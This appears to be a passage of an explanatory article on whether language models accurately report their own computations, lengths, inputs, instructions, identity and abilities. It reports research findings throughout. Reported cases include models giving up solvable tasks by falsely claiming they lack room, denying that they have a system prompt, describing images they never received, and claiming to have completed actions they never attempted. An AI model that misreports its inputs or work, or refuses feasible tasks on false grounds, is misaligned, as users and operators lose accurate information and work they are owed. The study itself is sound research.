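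The researchers trained a copy of the model under study to explain the original's computations, and left the original unchanged. For comparison, they trained other models to explain the same computations. The table gives the share of answers about Qwen3 8B that were exactly right.

| Question about Qwen3 8B | Trained copy of Qwen3 8B | Trained Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B without this training |
|---|---|---|---|
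| Effect of replacing activations | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Effect of removing a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

Without the training, Qwen said for only 8.6% of the questions that removing the hint would change its answer, although removing it would have changed the answer to roughly half of them. Training made a large difference, and it helped the copy of Qwen more than the other model.

Li and colleagues conclude from the results on features that a model explains another well if their activations are alike, which may account for that advantage. A language model scored each description out of 100 by comparing it with a reference. For features of Llama 3.1 8B, the trained copy averaged 76.2, Qwen3 8B averaged 70.3, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B reached 74.1 at best. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier model with similar activations, scored 77.0, which is not significantly different from the copy's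 score.

The training also carried over to new material. Li and colleagues trained the models on single features, then tested them on whole activations, which combine many features. They used each description to predict where in a text the activation would be strong, and correlated the predictions with the real values. The correlation was 0.50 for the trained copy of Llama 3.1 8B and only 0.21 for Qwen3 8B. But untrained Llama reached 0.43 when the researchers kept the best of five attempts, so training helped less here. Self-explanation had an advantage in all three groups of questions, but only after training on each group. This is a weaker result than a model learning to explain itself in general from training on one kind of question.

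None of these tasks required a model to look back at how it had produced an earlier answer. For the questions about features, the researchers inserted the activations into the explaining model's input, so it only had to interpret what it received. For the questions about hints, a retrained copy could predict what it would answer without the hint, rather than remember what had caused an earlier answer.

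The tasks also did not include explaining how a model had added two numbers. With suitable examples, Claude could probably learn to describe estimating the sum roughly and working out the last digit separately. That description would fit the 36 + 59 graph better than the explanation about carrying, but Claude might have learned it by rote too.

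## Can a model tell how long its own input and output are?

In the hotel chat, the model wrote a letter of 134 words and said it had 120. A chatbot that says "I have used about 10,000 tokens" or "this is exactly 200 words" is normally estimating too. The provider's software counts every token, but the model sees the count only if a program writes it into the context. The model also receives information about token positions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal character count shows that activations can hold a rough measure of length. To report a length correctly, a model would still have to turn that measure into an exact number.

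A length that a model states before writing is a plan. When a model opens a reply with "Here is a 200-word summary", it hasn't written the summary yet. The number stays in the context, and if the user later asks how long the summary is, the model can repeat "200" without counting anything.

Token counts also depend on the tokenizer. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) reports that one line of a puzzle solution, such as "Move disk 1 from Peg A to Peg C", takes about 25 tokens in Claude models and about 13 in the other models tested. The number of tokens "used" is also ambiguous. Some chat software removes the chain of thought from earlier turns, so a model may have written far more tokens than its context now contains.

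### Estimating the length of the context

Models that manage their own context need an accurate estimate of how full it is. In *Context Language Models*, Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) stored the context as a file that the model could edit, for example by deleting old search results or replacing them with notes. A model that underestimates the size of its context may start deleting too late and run out of space.

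The researchers gave three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the same 50 inputs of varying length, asked how many tokens the context contained, and compared the answers with the provider's count. On longer inputs, the models kept giving the same few values, such as 6,200, 9,800 and 10,400. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to underestimate, and GPT-5.4 came closest.

Shao and colleagues suspect that the recurring values come from token counts the models saw in training. A figure like 9,800 looks more like a measurement than 10,000 does, because people usually round their guesses. But if a model gives 9,800 for inputs of clearly different lengths, the figure depends only loosely on the actual length.

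In further runs, the researchers placed a running token count a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the input. The models' estimates improved, and later counts helped more. One would expect this if a model copies the number and estimates only the rest. For example, a model that misjudges any stretch of text by 20% would be off by 2,000 tokens on a 10,000-token input, but by only 500 if a note gave the count at 7,500.

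In their main experiments, Shao and colleagues had the software remind the model to edit its context when the context was 2,048 tokens from the limit. In another experiment, every tool result included the context's current size instead. When the researchers added a single instruction to shorten the context above 16,000, 24,000 or 32,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.6 adjusted its timing to the threshold.

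Anthropic gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 a running count of the space left in their context window, so these models can copy the number instead of guessing. But the count goes out of date as the model writes, and it isn't updated in a chat without tool calls.

### Counting words and writing to length

Researchers have tested more models on words than on tokens. In *TASE* (2025), Zhao, Wang and colleagues asked models to count the words in texts of 5 to 254 words, and to write a sentence on a given topic with an exact number of words in the same range. The Chinese and Korean versions used characters instead of words. On the two tasks combined, native speakers who answered a sample of the questions scored 98%. OpenAI's o3 scored 94%, DeepSeek-R1 52%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 38%, Claude Opus 4 29% and GPT-4.1 20%.

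Accuracy fell quickly as the texts got longer. On average, the models wrote sentences of the right length more than 60% of the time for targets under 10 words, but less than 10% of the time beyond 75 words. Their accuracy at counting the words in a given text fell from above 60% to below 20% over the same range. Only o3 stayed between 80 and 100% at all lengths. It can number the words in its chain of thought before it answers, but so can DeepSeek-R1, which did much worse. Training on such tasks raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 14B from 5% to 27%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may not apply to the leading models of 2026.

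*Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (Xie and Lee, 2025) reports much worse results for short sentences. Average accuracy across 11 models was at least 95% when the sentence had one or two words but below 20% when it had ten. However, the prompt asked how many "tokens" the sentence contained, while the correct answer for English was the number of words. A model that gave the true number of tokens would often have been marked wrong, so these figures probably understate how well the models count words.

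Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, tested whether models can tell how long their own text is. Three small open models summarised US government reports, with target lengths between 100 and 400 tokens. The researchers then gave each of the 1,000 summaries back to the model that wrote it and asked how long the summary was. In all three models, the error grew with the length of the summary.

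They argue that models miss length targets because they measure length poorly. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, estimated length much better in words than in tokens, and it also kept closer to targets in words. People often state word counts but rarely token counts, so training may have prepared the model better for words. A correlation across three models is weak evidence that poor measurement causes the misses. Giving a model the correct count while it writes is a better test.

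### Putting a counter in the text

Xiao and colleagues ran that test. At the end of each sentence, their software paused the model, counted the output so far and inserted the number into the text. The prompt explained what the number meant. The table shows how far, on average, the summaries missed their target lengths, which were 100 to 400 tokens or words, or 5 to 30 sentences.

| Model | Tokens, without → with count | Words, without → with count | Sentences, without → with count |
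|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 58 → 61 | 71 → 32 | 15.85 → 1.38 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52 → 23 | 61 → 21 | 3.83 → 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 109 → 34 | 33 → 16 | 2.94 → 0.25 |

The count reduced the error in every case except Qwen3 4B's token targets. There, the share of summaries within 10 tokens of the target rose from 12% to 21%, but the average error also rose slightly, so some summaries must have missed by more than before. The error fell to 26 tokens when the researchers added an example of how to use the count, so this model, the smallest, apparently needed the example as well as the count.

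Another language model, used as a judge, gave slightly lower ratings to most of the summaries written with the count. On general questions, the models sometimes reached the target length but gave worse answers. The researchers trained them further to address this.

Xie and Lee prompted the model to count in its output by writing a number before every word, counting down from the requested length. A four-word message would read "4 Your 3 refund 2 is 1 ready 0", and software removes the numbers afterwards. At each word, the model only has to subtract one from the last number it wrote, so it never has to keep a total within a forward pass.

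For English texts of 1 to 1,000 words, the countdown raised the share with exactly the right length from 1.9% to 94.2% for GPT-4.1, from 0.7% to 86.8% for DeepSeek-V3, and from 0.6% to 72.1% for Qwen3 8B. The results for GPT-4.1 nano are identical with and without the countdown, down to the second decimal of the average error, which suggests a copying mistake in the table.

The countdown also caused some large errors. With it, OpenAI's o4-mini reached the exact length 51.2% of the time, up from 41.6%, but its average error rose from 4% to 48% of the requested length. It sometimes refused or stopped after a few numbers. Xie and Lee suspect that the countdown resembled a request to reveal the model's hidden reasoning.

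Longer texts remained difficult. On targets from 16 to 8,192 words or characters, the countdown raised GPT-4.1's rate of exact matches from 4.5% to 39.1% and cut its average deviation from 22% to 6%. Across all models in this test, 87% of the remaining failures were one word or character short, because the model had merged a number with the word that followed it.

The paper's abstract overstates the results. It reports that GPT-4.1 reached the exact length above 95% of the time on MT-Bench-LI, a set of varied instructions with length targets, with no loss of answer quality. The results table gives 74.9%, and the quality score fell from 4.84 to 4.06. When the model first wrote a free draft and then revised it with the countdown, the quality score rose to 5.33, but the model reached the exact length 66.9% of the time.

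A claim about length is much better grounded after either method, because the count is in the model's context. If software deletes the numbers before the next turn, a later answer about length is an estimate again. The user can check the length with a word processor.

### Misjudging the room that is left

A wrong estimate can also affect what a model does. Igbinedion and colleagues use the term "context anxiety" for cases where a model writes that it lacks the room for a task although it has enough. They say the software company Cognition coined the term for changes in Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour near its token limit. The term describes what the model writes and does, without implying that it has feelings.

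Researchers tested six models on the Tower of Hanoi. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves and 12 disks need 4,095. The models had to write out every move. A language model then searched their reasoning for statements that the full answer would be too long to write. Claude Sonnet 3.7 abandoned the task on these grounds in 73% of its failures. The share was 66% for DeepSeek-R1, 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

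After each solution, the researchers asked the model how many tokens its answer had taken. Its estimates were on average 24% too high when its reasoning contained such statements and 19% too low when it did not. After adjusting for model and number of disks, accuracy was 15 percentage points lower with the statements. Correct answers with the statements were also about 2,300 tokens (54%) longer.

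Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that models abandon solvable problems because they overestimate how many tokens the solutions require. But the researchers asked for the estimates only after the model had finished, so the results can't show that it made a wrong estimate before giving up. A more direct test would be to tell the model the correct length before it starts and measure whether it abandons fewer problems.

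Some of the statements may also have been true. At about 25 tokens per move, a Claude model would need roughly 102,000 tokens for the 12-disk solution, but the researchers had limited its output to 64,000. Yet the paper reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 2% of these problems, so one of the figures must be wrong. The 10-disk solution would take about 26,000 tokens, well within the limit.

A second task avoids this problem. The models had to find the shortest path through a grid, and the researchers estimated that even the largest grid needed only about 7,000 tokens. Models that wrote about a lack of room were again less accurate. Their correct answers were longer than usual on the Tower of Hanoi but shorter than usual here, so the link with accuracy held in both tasks but the loss of efficiency did not. The automatic detector is also imprecise. Compared with human readers on 50 samples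 of reasoning, it had a false-positive rate of 21% and missed 20% of the cases they had found.

Training can make a model less likely to write that it lacks room. The researchers trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on correct solutions whose reasoning contained no such statements, using only problems with even numbers of disks. On problems with five disks, the detected rate of these statements fell from 0.28 to 0.12, and accuracy rose from 77% to 83%, a gain of two problems out of 30. A model trained on all correct solutions, with or without the statements, solved only 47%. The first model also improved from 3% to 30% on small grids, which were not in its training. It may have learned to write less about a lack of room without getting any better at measuring length.

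It is unclear how much a token count like Anthropic's helps here. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which can receive one, abandoned far fewer problems than Claude Sonnet 3.7, but the two models differ in many other ways. The count also covers the whole context, so a model given only that count can still hit a separate, lower limit that a developer has set on a single answer.

### Elapsed time

A model has even less basis for saying "I spent twenty minutes on this" than for a claim about length. A text stays in the context, where the model could in principle count its words, but the context doesn't record elapsed time. The model can't work out the time from the number of tokens either, because writing speed depends on the hardware and how busy it is. The model can only guess, and in Garikaparthi's tests such guesses were several times too high.

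A model can calculate a duration by subtracting the first time from the last if the messages have timestamps or if it calls a clock tool at the start and the end. A single reading at the end gives only the time of day, so any duration the model states is still a guess.

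## Why do models describe images and files they never received?

In March 2023, ChatGPT could not open web pages. To show this, the programmer Simon Willison asked it to summarise four Ars Technica articles whose addresses he had made up (*ChatGPT couldn’t access the internet*, 2023). The first two addresses were about Taylor Swift secretly being a panda and discovering a new breed of panda. ChatGPT declined to summarise these on the grounds that they were fictional. The third address was about Swift's arguments for science education and contained the date March 2023. ChatGPT treated that date as being in the future and declined again. When Willison changed the year to 2021, ChatGPT summarised the nonexistent article, including a tweet about a science teachers' conference.

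None of the four pages existed, so ChatGPT's responses depended only on how plausible the words in each address were. The refusals made the summary more convincing because they looked like the result of trying to open the pages. Even Willison briefly wondered whether ChatGPT had gained web access.

In March 2023, Willison gave ChatGPT a link to a Google document that anyone with the link could open. ChatGPT correctly replied that it couldn't read the document, but then asked for a publicly accessible link, which would not have helped. GPT-4, released that month, sometimes explained that it couldn't access websites and sometimes made up the page's contents, and Willison could not find a pattern in which response it gave. In April, he wrote in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them* (2023) that he still saw people misled every day by made-up descriptions of web pages.

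A few weeks after Willison's first article, OpenAI began testing a browsing mode that fetched pages and displayed a note when it had done so. By August 2024, Willison had marked the article as out of date for ChatGPT, but warned that other chatbots might still behave as ChatGPT had. A browsing tool helps because it puts the page's text, or an error message, into the context. If neither arrives, the model still lacks the page's contents, as ChatGPT did in 2023.

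### Descriptions of absent images

Many chatbots also accept images. In most of these models, one part of the network converts an image into lists of numbers, which take up positions in the context alongside the text. If an upload fails, those positions are missing and only the user's question remains.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) studied this behavior, which they call a mirage when a model describes an image it did not receive and expresses no uncertainty. They distinguish mirages from hallucinations, which they define as false details about a real input or within an otherwise valid task. A mirage is also a confabulation in the sense used here, because a model that writes "in this image" is making a false claim about its own input, even if its answer happens to be right.

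The researchers' test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories that include chest X-rays, licence plates, circuit diagrams and paintings. They sent the models only the text of each question. GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty, and every response that did neither counted as a mirage. All the leading models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added a common test instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90 to 100% of the time.

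The descriptions were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate as BYR 3342 and reported 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described textbook features of kidney, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described those of heart muscle.

Invented medical findings were biased towards disease. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of image they had not supplied, including a brain scan and a picture of a skin mole, and repeated each request 200 times. The model named a disease more often than it answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis, although those two were among the most frequent individual outcomes. Many of the diseases were urgent, such as melanoma and a severe type of heart attack. The prompt asked for a "final diagnosis", which may have encouraged the model to name a disease. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026),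 in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, suggest that the bias also comes from training data, where the typical image is not a normal one because people mostly collect and discuss images that show something noteworthy.

### Right answers without the image

A mirage can also lead to a correct answer. Asadi and colleagues gave four models the questions from six standard tests of image and video understanding, with and without the images. On average, accuracy without images was 70 to 80% of accuracy with them. The next table shows results for three of the models on three multiple-choice tests, calculated from the paper's counts of correct answers.

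| Test | Random guessing | GPT-5.1, without → with images | Gemini 2.5 Pro, without → with images | Gemini 3 Pro, without → with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20% | 43.8% → 61.5% | 44.9% → 63.5% | 32.1% → 68.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20% | 43.9% → 65.5% | 49.2% → 65.9% | 37.9% → 77.8% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25% | 47.9% → 76.0% | 49.6% → 68.0% | 44.6% → 81.0% |

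All three models did much better without images than random guessing would, so the questions and answer options must contain many clues to the answers. But the 70 to 80% figure makes images look less useful than they are, because it includes lucky guesses. On a yes/no test where a model scores 75% with images, tossing a coin would get 67% of that score. The paper also claims that every model's score without images was higher than the gain from adding them. By its own counts, this is false for Gemini 3 Pro on the two medical and microscopy tests, where the images more than doubled its accuracy.

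The researchers trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed, to find out how much the text of the questions reveals. On new questions from the same collection, it outperformed the leading models that had the images, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that described X-rays, some of them indistinguishable from the reference explanations, so a detailed visual explanation is no evidence that a model used an image.

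The researchers also removed every question that at least one of the three models in the table had answered correctly without images. This eliminated 74 to 77% of the questions and changed the ranking of the models on two of the three tests. Some of the removed questions probably do require the image, because if three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right about half the time.

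### What the question takes for granted

One of the Phantom-0 questions was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The question assumes that there is an X-ray and that it shows a fracture. A model that accepts both assumptions only has to choose a type of fracture.

Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked it to guess the answer and give its reason. Its accuracy was lower on all three tests in the table than when it wasn't given this warning. Across MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, the model did better without the warning in 23, worse in five and equally well in two. The researchers infer that a model uses hidden patterns in the test questions when it responds as if the image were present, but not when it has been told to guess.

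The experiment can't establish this, since it involved only one model and the new sentence asked for a guess and a reason as well as announcing that the image was missing. The original instructions also still told the model to answer from the image. The result does show that the wording of the prompt matters, even though the model lacked the image in both cases. A model may simply continue the situation that the prompt describes. Exam questions about images usually come with confident answers, while requests for a guess usually get more cautious ones.

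One objection to the whole study is that a model may only be going along with the user when the prompt implies an image. This objection has some force, because the researchers added "Answer based on the image" to some ambiguous questions, and their prompts for medical diagnoses stated that one image was attached. Chat apps noticed missing images more often than the same companies' models did through developer interfaces. But when the researchers wrote that there was one attachment, the apps failed about as often as the models did through those interfaces.

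The highest rates therefore measure how models respond to a false statement about their input. Describing a missing image is still a serious failure, because the context contains no image and the model could report that. In real use, a patient whose photo fails to upload will still write "look at this mole", and the software around the model may report an attachment. A program can prevent the failure by checking whether the image arrived and stating the result in the context.

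### Tests with blank and wrong images

Other researchers have found similar rates, mostly by giving models images that could not support an answer. Miah (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, reports mirage rates of 57 to 75% for 14 models on about 19,000 samples from ten subject areas. Ahmed and colleagues tested ten open models with black images and with wrong images from either the same subject area or a different one. The models answered as if they had the right image in 45 to 88% of cases.

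It is unclear whether newer or larger models do better. In the Mirage study, some newer versions had higher rates than their predecessors. But Ahmed and colleagues found that the rate in the Qwen 2.5 family fell from 45% at 7 billion parameters to 28% at 72 billion. None of the models named in these two studies is among the leading models of autumn 2026, so current rates may differ.

The exact figures also depend on the judge. Ahmed and colleagues compared two automatic judges with human labels, and both counted too many mirages. One used the prompt from the Mirage study with a smaller model, and fewer than half of the responses it flagged were mirages by the human labels. This was partly because it also flagged accurate descriptions of a wrong image, an error that can't occur when there is no image. The rate of over 60% on Phantom-0 may still be somewhat too high.

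### Text that someone has removed

Models can also fail to notice that part of a text is missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines or numbers deleted, and asked what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed changes to computer code. A simple program could compare the two versions without error.

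The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of missing lines that a model finds with the share of its listed lines that are missing. If ten lines are missing and a model lists eight, six of them correctly, these shares are 60% and 75%, and F1 is about 67%. Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning had the best average score, 71.2%. GPT-4.1 scored 49.3%, and the small open model Mixtral 8x7B scored 14.7%. Extended reasoning improved the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by only 7.9% on average, although it added about 8,000 tokens, more than the prompts contained.

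Three of the models did far better when the researchers inserted lines instead of deleting them. These models found nearly all the insertions in poems and scored at least 86% on code. But the inserted lines came from Harry Potter, so their style made them stand out. Inserting lines that resemble the rest of the document would make a fairer comparison.

Fu and colleagues suggest that attention is the cause, because a deleted line leaves no position for the model to attend to. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

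| Model | Poems, without → with marker | Number sequences, without → with marker | Code changes, without → with marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5 → 87.4 | 91.4 → 97.7 | 35.7 → 64.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.2 → 50.4 | 45.0 → 59.2 | 31.3 → 46.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 → 60.7 | 58.7 → 78.9 | 29.0 → 46.8 |

The gains fit the explanation but don't prove it, because the markers also show where each gap is and how many there are. This information would make the task easier whatever made it hard in the first place. Even with markers, GPT-4.1 mini scored only about 50% on poems, so it must have had other problems.

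The same idea might help explain mirages, since an absent image leaves no positions in the context either. A sentence stating that the image is missing would then work like the marker. But having something to attend to was evidently not enough to prevent mirages. Black images do take up positions, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still produced mirages for 74% of them, compared with 38% and 24% for the two kinds of wrong image.

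### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a more general account of why models answer when they don't know. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer the ones it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the researchers expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, even if the data contain no errors.

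Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests don't reward this. They award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore averages 0.3 points by guessing and zero by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

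They propose telling models to answer only if they are more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a probability p of being right, the expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t, whereas abstaining always scores zero. The table shows the expected score for two values of p.

| Required confidence t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at p = 30% | Expected score at p = 80% |
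|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.

This account is a good explanation of why a model would pick an option in a multiple-choice test without the image, but not of why it would describe an image. GPT-5.1 got 43.8% of the MicroVQA questions right without the images, and would have scored zero by declining to answer. However, "There is no image, but the answer is probably B" would earn the same point. Uncertainty isn't the main problem either. A model may be unsure what an X-ray would have shown, but it is clear from the context that it didn't receive one.

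Human ratings may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, and that models trained on their ratings learn to sound confident. A rater who sees only the response could easily prefer a definite description to a request for the missing image.

### What training with images leaves out

Ahmed and colleagues offer an explanation specific to images. Training examples normally pair a question with the right image, so a model never learns what to do without one. It may also have little reason to use the image. In training, a model receives a penalty, called the loss, that is larger the less probability it gave to the correct answer. The paper proves that the best possible model that ignores images has an average loss only

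I(A; V | Q)

higher than the best possible model that uses them. This quantity is the information that the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. Suppose the answer to a certain yes/no question is "yes" for 90% of images. A model that ignores the image but knows this proportion has an average loss of 0.47 bits, compared with zero for a model that reads every image perfectly. If the answer is "yes" for 99% of images, the difference is only 0.08 bits.

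The researchers suppose that when the image is missing, the model answers as if it had received a typical image for that question. This would explain the content of mirages better than the scoring account does, but they assume it and do not observe it inside a model. *Mirage Probes* (2026) looks for signs of mirages in models' activations. An answer alone doesn't show whether a model used the image it received, so the paper infers this by comparing answers with and without the image.

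The training experiments give the account some support. On one set of questions, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had a mirage rate of 45%. Further training on questions with the right images raised it to 96%. The increase may partly reflect a habit of answering briefly, since an instruction to answer directly had a similar effect. Adding examples in which the model declined to answer about a black image eliminated mirages for black images but left the rate above 90% for wrong images. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about the right image also helped little, leaving the rate at 77%.

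All ten models improved when they were first trained to match images to questions and then given examples of every kind of unusable image. Their rates fell from between 45 and 88% to between 3 and 18%. But they also declined some questions they could have answered. In four training runs, the Qwen model declined 3.5 to 25% of questions that came with the right image, compared with 2.6% before.

### A default that familiarity switches off

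Anthropic's researchers found a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku for declining to answer, using the same tracing method as for 36 + 59. The model did not recognise the name Michael Batkin. When the researchers asked which sport he plays, presenting the question as plain text to continue, the model wrote "Pickleball", but in a chat it apologised and said it had no record of him.

The tracing suggested that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default in any chat, and that features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. Features for people and subjects the model knows about suppress it, as they did for Michael Jordan, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers activated these familiarity features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed the same features for Jordan, the model sometimes responded with words that suggested uncertainty. These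 interventions had to be unusually strong, and activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan. The researchers therefore think they have found only part of the mechanism.

The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper he did not write. Some of the familiarity features were weakly active, and when the researchers strongly suppressed them, the model declined to answer.

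Missing inputs could cause the same kind of failure. Chest X-rays are a familiar subject, as were Taylor Swift and Ars Technica in Willison's test, so the words of a request might switch off the model's default of saying it can't answer, even though the file never arrived. The model would then describe an image typical of its training data. But the Anthropic experiments concerned names and papers in one model and did not test whether a missing image activates the "can't answer" features.

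## Are models right about their instructions, identity and abilities?

When an image fails to arrive, the context contains nothing for the model to report. A system prompt is easier to report because its whole text is in the context. The context includes the model's name only if someone has written it there, and it may cover some of the model's abilities in a list of tools. In one reply, a chatbot may copy its instructions from the context, repeat a name from training and guess its abilities, all in the same confident tone.

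### Reciting a system prompt

In the hotel chat, the model correctly told the clerk that its system prompt asked for British spelling and a signature from the front desk. Models are good at copying text, but when asked about the system prompt, they may paraphrase or summarize it instead. A model might turn "use British spelling" into "write in a formal British style", which adds a formality the hotel didn't request. When summarizing a long prompt, it might include a rule but omit the exceptions.

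A model may also deny that it has instructions. Suppose the hotel adds a line asking the model to keep the prompt confidential, and the model tells the clerk that it has no special instructions. This is false, even though the prompt is in the model's context. A model without a system prompt could truthfully give the same answer, so the clerk can't tell from the denial whether a prompt exists. The model could keep the prompt confidential without saying anything false by answering "I can't discuss my instructions."

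When there is no system prompt, a model can make the opposite error and invent one. The question "What does your system prompt say?" presupposes a prompt, much as the question about the fracture presupposed an X-ray. Many published prompts begin by telling the model that it is a helpful assistant, so a model can easily write one that looks real.

The operator can check a recited prompt against the original, and outsiders can compare it with the prompts that some developers publish. If a recited passage matches thirty distinctive words of a published prompt, the model is unlikely to have made them up. It could still have learned them in training, because developers train later models on web text that includes published prompts. A match is stronger evidence that the model is reciting its actual prompt if the developer first published that prompt after the model's training ended. A mismatch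 is harder to interpret, because companies such as Anthropic also use versions that they don't publish.

Developers sometimes comment on a particular instruction or restriction. In February 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump "spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company's chief engineer attributed the block to a former OpenAI employee. Because he had access to xAI's records, his statement is better evidence that the block existed than anything Grok could have told users, but it doesn't confirm the exact wording of any prompt that Grok recited.

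Another common check is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. This is weaker evidence than a match with a published text, because every answer comes from the same weights and context. If training has made one stock prompt very likely, the model will invent that prompt repeatedly. Suppose five answers agree 95% of the time when the model is copying a real prompt and 80% of the time when it is inventing a stock one. If the two explanations start out equally likely, agreement raises the probability of a real prompt from 50% to only 54%. At a low sampling temperature, the answers would nearly always agree, whether the prompt was real or invented.

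Agreement on an odd detail, such as the front-desk signature, is more informative, since a model would rarely invent the same oddity five times. If the answers contradict each other and the prompt hasn't changed, at least one of them must be wrong.

### Which model is answering?

A 2026 survey tested how accurately models state their own names. The researchers asked 190 models eight short questions, such as "Who are you?", in eight languages. They collected five answers to each question in each language, or 320 per model. They used no system prompt, but companies that host models sometimes add a hidden one, which could supply or conceal a name. To check for this, the researchers sent a very short message such as "hi" and looked at how many input tokens the host counted. They excluded hosts whose count was too high and sent all of a model's questions to one fixed host. Another language model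 then extracted the name from each answer.

About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, and about 8% of all answers contained one. The median model was wrong in less than 1% of its answers, so a minority of models must have made most of the errors. ChatGPT and Claude were the most common wrong names.

Models' accuracy depended heavily on the language of the question. Overall, they made the fewest mistakes in English and the most in Japanese. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese. The Qwen 2.5 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, often gave wrong names in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese. A model has the same weights in every language, so if it were reading its name from some record of itself, the language wouldn't change the answer.

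Training data better explains why models give the wrong name. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, a lot of text appeared on the web in which an AI assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT. A model trained on this text learns that assistants usually give that name, and the habit can persist even after its developer adds examples with the right one. In Chinese text, the assistant is more likely to be DeepSeek or Qwen, which would explain why Claude sometimes gives those names in Chinese.

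Some wrong names may come from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers and the new model can pick up the other's name. When three models in the Kimi K2 series, from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave a wrong name, it was Claude about 95 to 100% of the time. This consistency fits distillation but doesn't prove it, because a large amount of Claude's writing on the web could have a similar effect. It also shows that a model's answers can agree with each other and still be wrong. Another model, Perceptron Mk1, was wrong in 88% of its answers but gave more than a dozen different names, so it seems not to have learned any one identity.

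The researchers also compared several services that host Claude Opus 4.8. The model gave the wrong name for itself significantly more often on Google's Vertex service than on Anthropic's own. Nobody has established why, but the software that runs a model may affect even the name it gives.

The survey counted an answer as wrong only if it named the wrong model family, so a new Claude that gave an older Claude's name would have counted as correct. Models usually make that mistake because their training text was written before they existed. Heron 4's training text, for example, dates from when people were writing about Heron 3.

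The hotel could correct the answer by adding the line "You are Heron 4" to the system prompt. The model would then only have to copy the name, but it would probably copy "You are Juniper" just as readily. If the hotel later switched to Heron 5 and forgot to update the line, the new model would still call itself Heron 4. The answer is only as reliable as the person who maintains the line. Whoever runs the software can instead check the settings or logs to see which model is answering.

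### What can a model know about its abilities?

A model's abilities depend partly on the neural network and partly on the software around it. The network determines whether the model can translate Finnish, but the model can send an email only if someone has connected an email tool. Successful sending also depends on passwords, permissions and servers. The model's context lists its tools but doesn't show whether the servers are working.

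According to OpenAI's help page *How to Ask ChatGPT About Its Features*, ChatGPT can use the tools available in a chat, describe which features are active, and try an action and report the result. It can't observe network connections or the status of OpenAI's systems, run diagnostics, or predict whether a tool will work before trying it. When ChatGPT writes "There seems to be an issue with tool access", it is reasoning from the conversation and has not detected a fault.

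OpenAI therefore advises users to request an action directly, for example by asking ChatGPT to save a note to memory rather than asking whether it has access to memory. The attempt puts a result or an error message into the context, which the model can then report. This advice relies on ChatGPT reporting failure correctly, but models sometimes claim to have completed actions they never attempted, so checking the list of saved memories is safer.

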